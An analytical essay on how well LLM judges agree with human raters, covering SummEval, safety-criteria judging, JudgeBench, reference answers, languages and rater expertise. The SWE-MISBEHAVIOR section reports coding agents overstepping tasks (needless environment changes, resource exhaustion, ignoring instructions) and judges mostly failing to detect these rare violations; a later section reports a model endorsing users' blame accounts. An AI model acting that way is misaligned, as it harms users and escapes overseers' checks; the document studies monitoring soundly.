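The wording of the fluency criterion may be one reason for the low marks. Under SummEval's instructions, sentences should have "no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences", but its summaries are all in lower case. A judge that applies this literally has to mark down every summary, which the experts clearly didn't do. Haldar and colleagues think that their rubric, which also ruled out formatting problems, may have contributed. The wording is probably not the whole explanation, because fluency was still the worst criterion when Haldar and Hockenmaier used a prompt that mentioned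 neither formatting nor capital letters. Their prompt did list spelling and punctuation, however.

Researchers who use the benchmark also define fluency differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* found that only one of three papers gave the judge SummEval's definition. That paper also described the lowest score as "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. Another gave no definition and asked for a score from 1 to 10. G-Eval, a widely used set of judge prompts, had the judge rate fluency from 1 to 3, using criteria unlike those the human raters had seen. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that this mismatch significantly lowered ChatGPT's correlation with human ratings when the model analysed the summary before rating it.

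Missing evidence is an unlikely cause, since a reader needs only the summary to judge its fluency. The judges' activations, the numbers they compute while reading, also seem to contain the relevant information. Haldar and colleagues trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the experts' ratings from a judge's activations. On summaries not used in training, the probes' alpha for fluency was 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, about as high as the experts' agreement with each other.

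Some of that gain must come from correcting the overall level of the scores, because a probe trained on expert ratings also learns that experts give mostly 5s. The same articles and summarising systems appeared in the training and test data, so a probe could also score well partly by identifying a weak system. On consistency, where Gemma's scores already agreed well with the experts, its probe did worse than the scores themselves (0.56 against 0.64).

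### Six safety criteria

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges six yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies. GPT-4o mini wrote the replies, 300 to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as credit and hiring, and 56 to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. The study has no human labels, so its figures show how well the judges agreed with one another. For the English replies, they were:

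| Question | Advice: percent agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: percent agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Are there enough warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its answer? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
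| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judges are less reliable on advice than on violence, but their data don't fully support this for helpfulness and warnings. The judges matched about equally often in both groups, and alpha is lower for advice only because one answer was much more common among the advice replies. Those replies were therefore a poor test of whether the judges could tell a helpful reply from an unhelpful one.

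Refusal is the extreme case, since the judges almost never labelled GPT-4o mini's replies as refusals to give advice. If three of the six judges labelled one reply a refusal, and no judge labelled any other reply that way, alpha would be 0.40, the published figure. With two judges it would be 0.20 and with four it would be 0.60, so changing one judge's label on one reply would move alpha by 0.20. When every label is the same, alpha is undefined because observed and expected disagreement are both zero. This happened when the researchers compared GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts on the advice replies across six languages.

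The judges did disagree about whether advice was safe, mostly because of one judge. Averaged over the six languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the other judges on only 45% of the advice replies, while the other five agreed with one another on 93%. Haiku rated most of the replies unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The prompt's list of unsafe content includes "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences", so Haiku may have followed the criterion more closely than the other judges did.

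The cultural sensitivity criterion itself seems vague. On the violence requests, the judges agreed 54% of the time and alpha was close to zero, so the low alpha wasn't caused by one answer dominating. Some verdicts depended on whether a reply mentioned cultural details at all, and others on whether it contained stereotypes. Most of the replies to these requests were refusals or standard disclaimers, and it is hard to say what would make a refusal culturally sensitive.

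"Enough warnings" also doesn't define how much is enough. Command A was more willing than the other judges to call the warnings sufficient, and agreed with them on only 59% of the advice replies. Judges can also fail to notice that something is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a one-sentence prediction of a woman's credit score safe in English, then called the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning.

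### Rare violations

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, checked judges against people on a task where most violations are rare. Three annotators labelled 200 runs of coding agents, and the majority vote became the reference label. Three judges then looked for four kinds of misbehaviour, with kappa in brackets:

| Misbehaviour | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
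|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong files | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Not following instructions | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Changing the environment needlessly | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Exhausting resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

On resource exhaustion, the three judges' kappas are almost identical, even though their percent agreement with human raters ranges from 48% to 98%. Only one set of counts fits all six figures. In that set, human raters found the problem in three of the 200 runs. Sonnet flagged one run and Gemini flagged ten, but neither flagged any of those three. DeepSeek flagged 105, including two of the three. For needless changes to the environment, the figures imply a single violation, which all three judges missed.

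Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas mostly to the rarity of violations. Rarity lowers kappa, but not necessarily to zero. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs would have a kappa of 0.85 if half the runs contained a violation, and still 0.33 if three in 200 did. Gemini did worse than that on resource exhaustion, but three violations are too few to say much about its skill. A judge that normally catches half of violations would miss all three one time in eight.

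The judges may also have had less information than the annotators. Annotators could consult running times and exit codes, where these existed, to assess resource exhaustion, and could compare snapshots from before and after the run to assess changes to the environment. The judges' prompts contained only the task and the log of the agent's actions.

The judges did poorly at assessing whether agents followed instructions, even though neither label was rare: Gemini's figures imply an expected agreement of only 56%. The researchers attribute the poor results to the difficulty of tracking every action through a long log and working out whether the combined result meets the requirements. File reading is easier to check because the prompt names the files the agent should have read, but only Gemini did well on it. About 27 runs contained a file-reading violation, so a judge that never flagged one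 would have matched people about 86% of the time, slightly more than Sonnet and DeepSeek did.

### Scores near the maximum

Numerical scores have the same problem when nearly all the texts deserve similar marks, as Li and colleagues' MT-Bench results showed. Suppose two raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the texts' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between the raters' scores is 0.80. If nearly all the texts are excellent and their true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the correlation falls to 0.26, although the raters are just as precise.

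In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten pieces of AI-written business advice from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between Claude's scores and the managers' averages was 0.92 for the quality of the justification, 0.90 for keeping to constraints, 0.70 for agreement with the recommendation and 0.53 for actionability. The researchers attribute the lower correlation for actionability to near-maximum scores.

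However, the managers' scores were near the maximum on all four criteria. Their average was 4.61 for actionability and 4.66 for keeping to constraints, where the correlation was 0.90. Claude's average was highest for actionability, at 4.10, so a narrower range in its scores may be part of the explanation. Chance is at least as good an explanation. With ten items, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.53 runs from about −0.15 to 0.87, and even the gap between the highest and lowest of the four correlations isn't clearly larger than chance would produce.

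### How to tell the causes apart

Checking three things separately for each criterion usually narrows down the cause of a low kappa or alpha: how the human raters and the judge distributed their scores, how often the judge's scores exactly matched the human scores, and how well the human raters agreed with each other.

| Score distributions | Percent agreement | Agreement between people | Likely cause |
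|---|---|---|---|
| People and judge both give nearly everything the same score | High | Also low after correcting for chance | Too few differences to measure |
| Both spread their scores | Low | Also low | Vague or subjective criterion |
| Judge's scores are at a different level | Low | Clearly higher | Judge uses the scale differently |
| Similar, and spread out | Low | Clearly higher | Missing evidence or lack of skill |

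Fluency in SummEval fits the third row, since the experts agreed with each other reasonably well and the judges gave far fewer 5s. Relevance is closest to the second row. The refusal labels for advice belong in the first row based on the judges' own agreement, but there are no human labels to complete the test.

Several causes can operate at once, and a criterion in the first row may also be vague or hard to judge. Checking for this requires a sample with more of the rare cases. Kappa will change with the proportion of violations in the sample, so it is better to report the share of violations the judge caught and the share of clean items it wrongly flagged. Neither share depends directly on how common violations are, and the second can often be measured even when violations are scarce. For example, DeepSeek wrongly flagged 103 of the 197 runs in which people had found no resource exhaustion,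 which is enough to reject it as a judge of that criterion.

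## Differences across domains, and whether judges have strengths of their own

A domain can affect agreement in two ways. It may be harder for every judge, or particular judges may be better in particular domains. Only the latter is the kind of strength that Bedemariam and colleagues propose. The made-up kappas below show the difference. Law is 0.20 harder than news on average in both cases:

| | Law is just harder: news | Law is just harder: law | Judges have own strengths: news | Judges have own strengths: law |
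|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Judge A keeps its lead of 0.10 if law is just harder, but another judge overtakes it if the judges have strengths in particular subjects. A lead that only widens is weaker evidence of such strengths, because hard questions separate good judges from poor ones in any subject.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

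Norman and colleagues gave 21 judges the same comparison prompt on three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. Kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench and from 0.616 to 0.898 on RewardBench. Some judges' ranks changed a great deal:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
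| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8th) | 0.309 (18th) | 0.745 (18th) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Ranks on MT-Bench mean little by themselves, because the kappas of neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. If exactly one of two judges matches the human label on 15% of comparisons, the difference between their kappas has a standard error of about 0.013. Llama, which ranks 5th, could then be anywhere from 2nd to 13th. The true uncertainty is greater, because all the comparisons come from the same 80 questions. On JudgeBench, Llama's kappa has a standard error of about 0.05, and adding two standard errors would raise it only to 16th. Llama does rank lower on JudgeBench than on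 MT-Bench, but the drop may be much smaller than 15 places.

Mostly the same judges do well on JudgeBench and RewardBench, where one answer is supposed to be clearly better. The published ranks on these two benchmarks have a Spearman's rho of 0.89, but the ranks on MT-Bench have a rho of only about 0.50 with either of them. Sampling noise in the MT-Bench kappas would lower a correlation of 0.89 only to about 0.8, even if the repeated questions tripled the variance, so MT-Bench seems to measure something different. Its labels are people's preferences in open conversation, and a judge's kappa there also depends on how it handles ties.

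Norman and colleagues limited some models' built-in reasoning, which may also explain some of the changes in rank. DeepSeek V3.2 ran with its reasoning switched off. The study's table of settings shows no restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, though another passage lists MiniMax among the restricted models. GPT-oss and MiniMax both did much better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while DeepSeek fell ten places. A judge that could reason would have an advantage on difficult problems in any subject.

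### Four domains in one benchmark

JudgeBench itself covers four domains. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, took exam, puzzle, maths and programming questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept questions that it answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. A judge had to choose the right answer in both orders, or choose it once and call a tie the other time. A judge that guessed independently in each order would score 25%. With the same prompt, four older models got these percentages right:

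| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Maths (56) | Coding (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49% | 43% | 64% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 12 points on knowledge and lost by 9 on maths. This resembles the right-hand side of the made-up table, but it could be chance. The maths gap is only five pairs, and the lead changes by about two standard errors between the two domains. With 15 models in the full table, a few such reversals would occur by chance.

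DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to have a real strength. It was 3 points behind Sonnet on knowledge but 18 points ahead on the other three domains combined, a difference of about three standard errors. This is probably because R1 reasons at length before giving a verdict. Reasoning helps a judge work through a puzzle or a program, but it helps less with remembering a fact.

A judge can also appear strong because of which model wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Sonnet was therefore the better judge on the first set and GPT-4o on the second. The method selects questions that the model writing the answers finds difficult, which puts that model at a disadvantage as a judge. This effect may partly explain GPT-4o's low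 rank on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study.

### Twenty datasets with human labels

JUDGE-BENCH, a separate collection with a similar name, covers many more tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models' judgments with human labels on 20 datasets containing over 70,000 items. The datasets include translations, dialogues, summaries and reasoning, and most are in English. The models usually received the same instructions as the human raters.

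Agreement varied much more between datasets than between judges. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary part of LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow instructions, and −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety. Of the six judges with the most complete responses, five had average kappas between 0.21 and 0.28, and the sixth, Command R+, averaged 0.10.

Differences between the datasets' averages account for about 77% of the variation in the published kappas for these six judges on 17 sets of categorical labels, and differences between the judges' averages account for 5%. The remaining 18% comes from judges doing better or worse on a dataset than those averages predict. Special strengths could explain at most this 18%, which also includes sampling noise. About two-fifths of the 18% comes from eight of the 102 kappas. Six are for Persona Chat, a dialogue dataset with erratic results,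 and two are near-zero scores by Command R+ on tasks where the other judges did well.

Bavaresco and colleagues found that the models that correlated best with people varied with the quality being judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had the highest correlations on acceptability and verbosity, and two Mixtral models had the highest on coherence and consistency. To count as a strength, such a lead should carry over to similar texts, but it doesn't always. On SummEval's news summaries, Mixtral 8x22B had an average correlation of 0.54 with people and GPT-4o had 0.35. On NewsRoom, another set of news summaries, GPT-4o had 0.59 and Mixtral 8x22B had 0.44.

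Safety and toxicity were among the hardest qualities for all the judges, partly because of the test itself. Models often refused to judge sensitive items or gave an explanation instead of a label, and the researchers replaced these invalid responses with random labels. This pulls kappa towards zero but not below it, so GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 must reflect systematic differences between its labels and the human ones. People also disagreed on these items. In two of the three sets of safety labels, the kappa between one person and the combined human label was only 0.27 or 0.32.

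### Sending each item to the best judge

If judges have useful strengths, matching judges to items should beat using the best judge for everything. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) tested this in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, using small open models and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used human labels or answer keys to find which judges added information overall and which did so only for a certain type of item. They then tested the resulting plan on new items.

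On LLMBar, the plan raised accuracy from 68.2% for the best single judge to 73.3%. On SummEval and a large set of Chatbot Arena votes, it used only one judge and gained nothing. Special strengths may explain little of the LLMBar gain, because the plan used an average of 3.5 judges per item. The squared error of the predicted labels was 0.218 for the best single judge, 0.188 for the plan, and 0.197 for a panel of about the same size chosen without regard to item type. Simply combining several judges thus produced about 70% of the reduction in squared error.

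Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tried to predict which of ten judges would be close to the human score on each item, using features such as the text's length, difficulty and topic. The system's scores agreed with human scores better than those of any single judge or fixed panel, but it worked best when combining five to eight of the ten judges. If one judge were clearly best for each kind of text, a much smaller panel should have been enough.

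### Judging answers to questions the judge can't answer

A judge can be stronger in a domain because it knows the subject. In Tan and colleagues' study, four models were about as accurate overall at judging pairs of answers as at answering the same questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered 64.6% correctly and judged 64.3% correctly. But all four were better at solving coding problems than at judging them, by 14 to 38 percentage points, and better at judging maths than at solving it. Llama 3.1 405B's published solving scores for maths and reasoning appear to have been swapped, since its printed maths score of 63.27% is impossible with 56 maths questions but matches 62 of the 98 reasoning questions. With the scores switched back, it judged only one more maths question correctly than it solved.

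Similar totals don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it gets wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked this question by question. They collected 1,200 answers to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new questions about business and finance. Analysts with finance degrees marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five models then judged the answers, with and without a reference answer, meaning a correct answer included in the prompt. The table shows their kappas with the human labels:

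| Judge | Judge's own answer right: no reference | Judge's own answer right: human reference | Judge's own answer wrong: no reference | Judge's own answer wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

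Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed less with the human analysts on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. Some of that gap could be statistical, because when most models fail a hard question, nearly all the labels are "incorrect", which lowers kappa. But kappa on the same questions was 0.55 to 0.72 when the judges were given a correct answer, so agreement well above chance was possible with those labels. The analysts had also seen the reference answers, which probably made it easier for judges with the same answers to agree with them.

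A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a reference known to be correct. When GPT-4o compared two answers using its own as the reference, kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on those it couldn't. A correct reference doesn't have to come from a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked about as well as human-written ones as references, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.69. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent.

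Reference answers can change which judge looks best. Han and colleagues gave all 54 of their judges the correct answers, and Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa with people, 0.813, compared with an average of 0.801 between people. The same model came last in Norman and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, where judges had no reference answers. For the eight models in both studies, the two rankings have a rank correlation of −0.26, which is no clear relationship with so few models. Mixtral didn't need a special talent for Han and colleagues' questions, because it only had to compare each answer with the correct one, whereas on JudgeBench it had to know or work out the answer.

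A reference answer helps an LLM judge less when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs where the question had one acceptable answer, though a correct answer often simply repeated the reference. When the reference was one of many possible texts, a judge given the reference instead of the source article scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge given neither. The reference also led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors.

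Gaps in knowledge probably explain little about the Amazon study, because everything its judges had to compare was in the prompt.

### Law, science and languages other than English

Results from specialised fields vary too much for the field itself to be the main explanation. In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. It reports a kappa of 0.45 for the one categorical judgment, and correlations from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement on questions about statutes, which works out to a kappa of 0.74. The human raters had the official answer to each question. In nearly all the disagreements, they accepted an answer that the judge rejected, often because it was correct but not specific enough.

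Legal experts also disagree with one another. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5 or 6. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. No judge, however accurate on Thai law, could agree closely with all three examiners.

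Judges can match experts in a technical field when the criteria are clear. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on three criteria. The kappas between judges and experts were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of kappas between pairs of experts on each criterion. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a study of oil-drilling reports, found that smaller judges missed errors in numbers and terminology even with structured prompts, while larger ones were more consistent. This suggests that technical text reveals the weaknesses of less capable judges, rather than that any one model is especially good at judging drilling reports.

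Language has a clearer effect. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages and measured whether each model gave the same verdicts on the same content in different languages. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged only about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor in languages with little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

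Agreement with people also varies by language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for direct scores. Agreement was especially low for Bengali in both formats, for Marathi and Punjabi in comparisons, and for Odia in direct scores. These results show that some languages are harder for judges in general. If one judge led in English and another in Bengali, that would be evidence that judges have strengths of their own.

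Reference answers may help here as well. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a judge given the correct answers agreed with labels checked by an author on 93% of 200 responses in four languages, with a kappa of 0.86. But deciding whether a short answer matches a known one is much easier than judging open-ended writing. This judge was also too strict, underestimating the tested model's accuracy by 6 to 9 points.

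## How raters' expertise affects agreement

An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on who supplies the reference labels. Bedemariam and colleagues include raters' expertise in their fourth explanation but don't say who their raters were, so the evidence has to come from studies in which experts and non-experts rated the same texts.

Expertise can change which errors a rater notices, how much each error counts, and how consistently the rater applies the same standard. The effect of noticing errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose half the texts in a set contain an error, and two raters are each right about a share a of the texts, with independent mistakes. Their kappa then follows from the same reasoning as a judge's agreement between runs:

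kappa = (2a − 1)²

*LongEval* (2023) describes a screening test much like this, in which people judged whether summaries contained planted errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience 90%. The formula predicts kappas of 0.06 and 0.64. The actual kappas were higher, at 0.15 and 0.71, perhaps because some errors were hard for everyone. Raters who miss many errors therefore agree less with each other, and even a perfect judge would agree less with them.

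Raters who notice the same errors can still disagree about how serious those errors are. Lay raters may share one set of priorities and specialists another, so agreement can be high within each group even when the two groups disagree. An LLM judge can then agree well with one group and poorly with the other.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same summaries

Three experts and a group of crowd workers rated SummEval's news summaries, following the same instructions. The experts had written about summarization for conferences or a thesis. Fabbri and colleagues accepted only crowd workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and set their pay to average $12 an hour.

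Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated alpha among the experts, among the crowd workers, and between the two groups. The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four criteria. The experts' alpha was lower than this on relevance (0.398) but much higher on consistency (0.798). Between the two groups, alpha was at most 0.247.

The two groups must have responded to different things, because neither noise in the ratings nor a difference in level can explain such a low figure. If both groups measured the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a rater from one group and a rater from the other should be about √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the agreement within each group. For consistency, that is √(0.50 × 0.798), or 0.63. A difference in level is ruled out because Fabbri and colleagues found that even the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close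 to zero.

One summary of a football story ended with "click here for the latest manchester united news". Experts rated its relevance 2.3 on average, while crowd workers rated it 4.4. The crowd workers' scores also varied little across criteria. For another summary, which repeated the word "camera", the experts' scores for fluency and consistency were 3.3 points apart, while the crowd workers' were only 0.4 apart. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers' overall impression of a summary influenced all four of their scores.

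A judge validated against only the experts or only the crowd workers may agree poorly with the other group. When two sets of labels are uncorrelated, the squares of a judge's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. A judge that correlates at 0.8 with the experts could therefore correlate at no more than 0.6 with the crowd workers, and no judge could exceed 0.71 with both. Changing the raters could change which judge looks best, even when all the judges are compared with the same labels.

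Some low agreement figures for LLM judges look less unusual when compared with those for crowd workers. Haldar and colleagues report an alpha of −0.39 between crowd workers and experts on fluency, about the same as Gemma 3's −0.42.

The experts' high agreement came partly from a second round of rating. In the first round, their alpha over all the criteria was 0.413, lower than the crowd workers' 0.492. They then rechecked every score that was more than two points away from another expert's, and they could see the other experts' scores while doing so. This raised alpha to 0.713. The same three experts rated in both rounds, so their expertise does not explain the increase, and some of it may reflect experts moving towards their colleagues' scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures for the experts presumably include these revisions.

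### Specialists and lay raters on health advice

The best-known comparison of specialists with lay raters is now old. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in its own field, one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. Ten lay raters per field then compared the same answers. The judge was GPT-4, with and without an instruction to act as an expert:

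| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and lay raters | 76% | 76% |

Every percentage for the judge is a multiple of 4%, or one question in 25, so the expert instruction seems to have changed the result by only one question in each comparison. That is too little to show that it helped. The gap between lay raters and specialists is larger, at nine questions out of 50, or about two standard errors if the comparisons are independent. The study reports p < 0.0001, which 50 questions can't support.

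The specialists' comments suggest that they noticed more errors and weighed them differently. One dietitian objected that an answer didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists often preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a patient.

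In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), experts, lay users and five models wrote criteria for judging answers about nutrition and maths teaching. Experts focused on factual accuracy and long-term benefit, while lay users focused on presentation and ease of use. The models' criteria mostly checked whether an answer did what the prompt asked. The three sets of criteria became more alike after everyone had seen some answers, so raters' priorities may differ most when they write their criteria before seeing any answers.

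Newer results don't support a general rule that LLM judges agree poorly with specialists. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to clinical questions, GPT-4o agreed with experts on correctness and relevance about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and sometimes better. However, GPT-4o was compared with the experts' average rating, which is easier to match than one expert's ratings.

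### Emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested experts, lay raters and recent LLM judges on the same replies, which GPT-5.6 Luna had written to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. The raters checked whether a reply soothed the user, reframed the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorsed the user's account of what happened and who was to blame.

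Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 replies. Ninety-four adults from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, rated a set of 90 that included those 60, with about three people per reply. The figures are quadratically weighted kappas, except for agreement between lay raters, which is an intraclass correlation:

| Who agreed | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
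|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The experts clearly agreed with each other more than lay raters did on soothing. The evidence is weaker for endorsement, because the experts' kappa of 0.40 has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues point out that the judges' higher figures for endorsement don't make them better raters than the experts, since averaging two experts' ratings removes some of the noise.

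Unlike in SummEval, noise may explain most of the lay raters' disagreement with experts on endorsement. Averaging three lay ratings raises reliability from 0.08 to about 0.21, and averaging two expert ratings raises it from 0.40 to 0.57. Even if both groups measured the same thing, the correlation between their averages would be only about √(0.21 × 0.57), or 0.35. The actual agreement was 0.41. For soothing and reframing, the same calculation gives 0.68 and 0.65, but the actual figures were only 0.53 and 0.51, so lay raters seem to have understood those two behaviours somewhat differently from experts. These conclusions are tentative because the sample had only 60 replies.

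Chi and colleagues emphasise that most lay raters missed many cases of endorsement. Of 30 cases that both experts had marked, the lay majority found 18, or 60%. But lay raters were also careful not to report endorsement that wasn't there:

| Behaviour | Cases found when present | Correctly marked absent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 145 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 147 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 146 |

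A rater who guessed would have a sum of 100. The three sums are almost identical, so the lay majority was about equally good at telling whether each of the three behaviours was present, but it was more reluctant to say that a reply endorsed the user's account.

The lay raters' overall opinions are a bigger problem for validating a judge. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed users' accounts more often when it wrote as a friend than when it wrote as a therapist, but lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A judge could match these helpfulness ratings well without detecting endorsement.

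### When experts disagree

Experts don't always agree with each other more than lay raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies on eight qualities. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and practising on examples, the intraclass correlation between single raters was only 0.087 to 0.295. The range was almost the same for Chi and colleagues' lay raters, who did a different task.

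Much of the disagreement was about standards, such as how clearly a reply had to state the limits of an AI system to score well. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on this quality, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the replies that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strictest gave 96% a 2.

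Alpha for this quality was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring low when another scored high. A large difference in how high the raters scored overall is a better explanation, since a rater who gives almost every reply the same score can't be ranking replies in the opposite order. Calibrating the scores could correct this difference, but it couldn't show whether the strict or the lenient standard was right.

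Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had an intraclass correlation of 0.20 for empathy and validation, while Chi and colleagues' two experts had a kappa of 0.80 for the similar quality of soothing. The psychiatrists were fully qualified, so a lack of expertise alone can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical views, while Chi and colleagues' raters came from the same programme. The two studies also used different rubrics and different methods of choosing replies.

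The difficulty of the texts can affect agreement more than the raters' qualifications do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, crowd workers, language models and the paper's authors, who were careful coders but not specialists in every subject. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Agreement among the authors fell similarly. A study that gives experts the hard cases and crowd workers the easy ones could therefore make the experts look less reliable.

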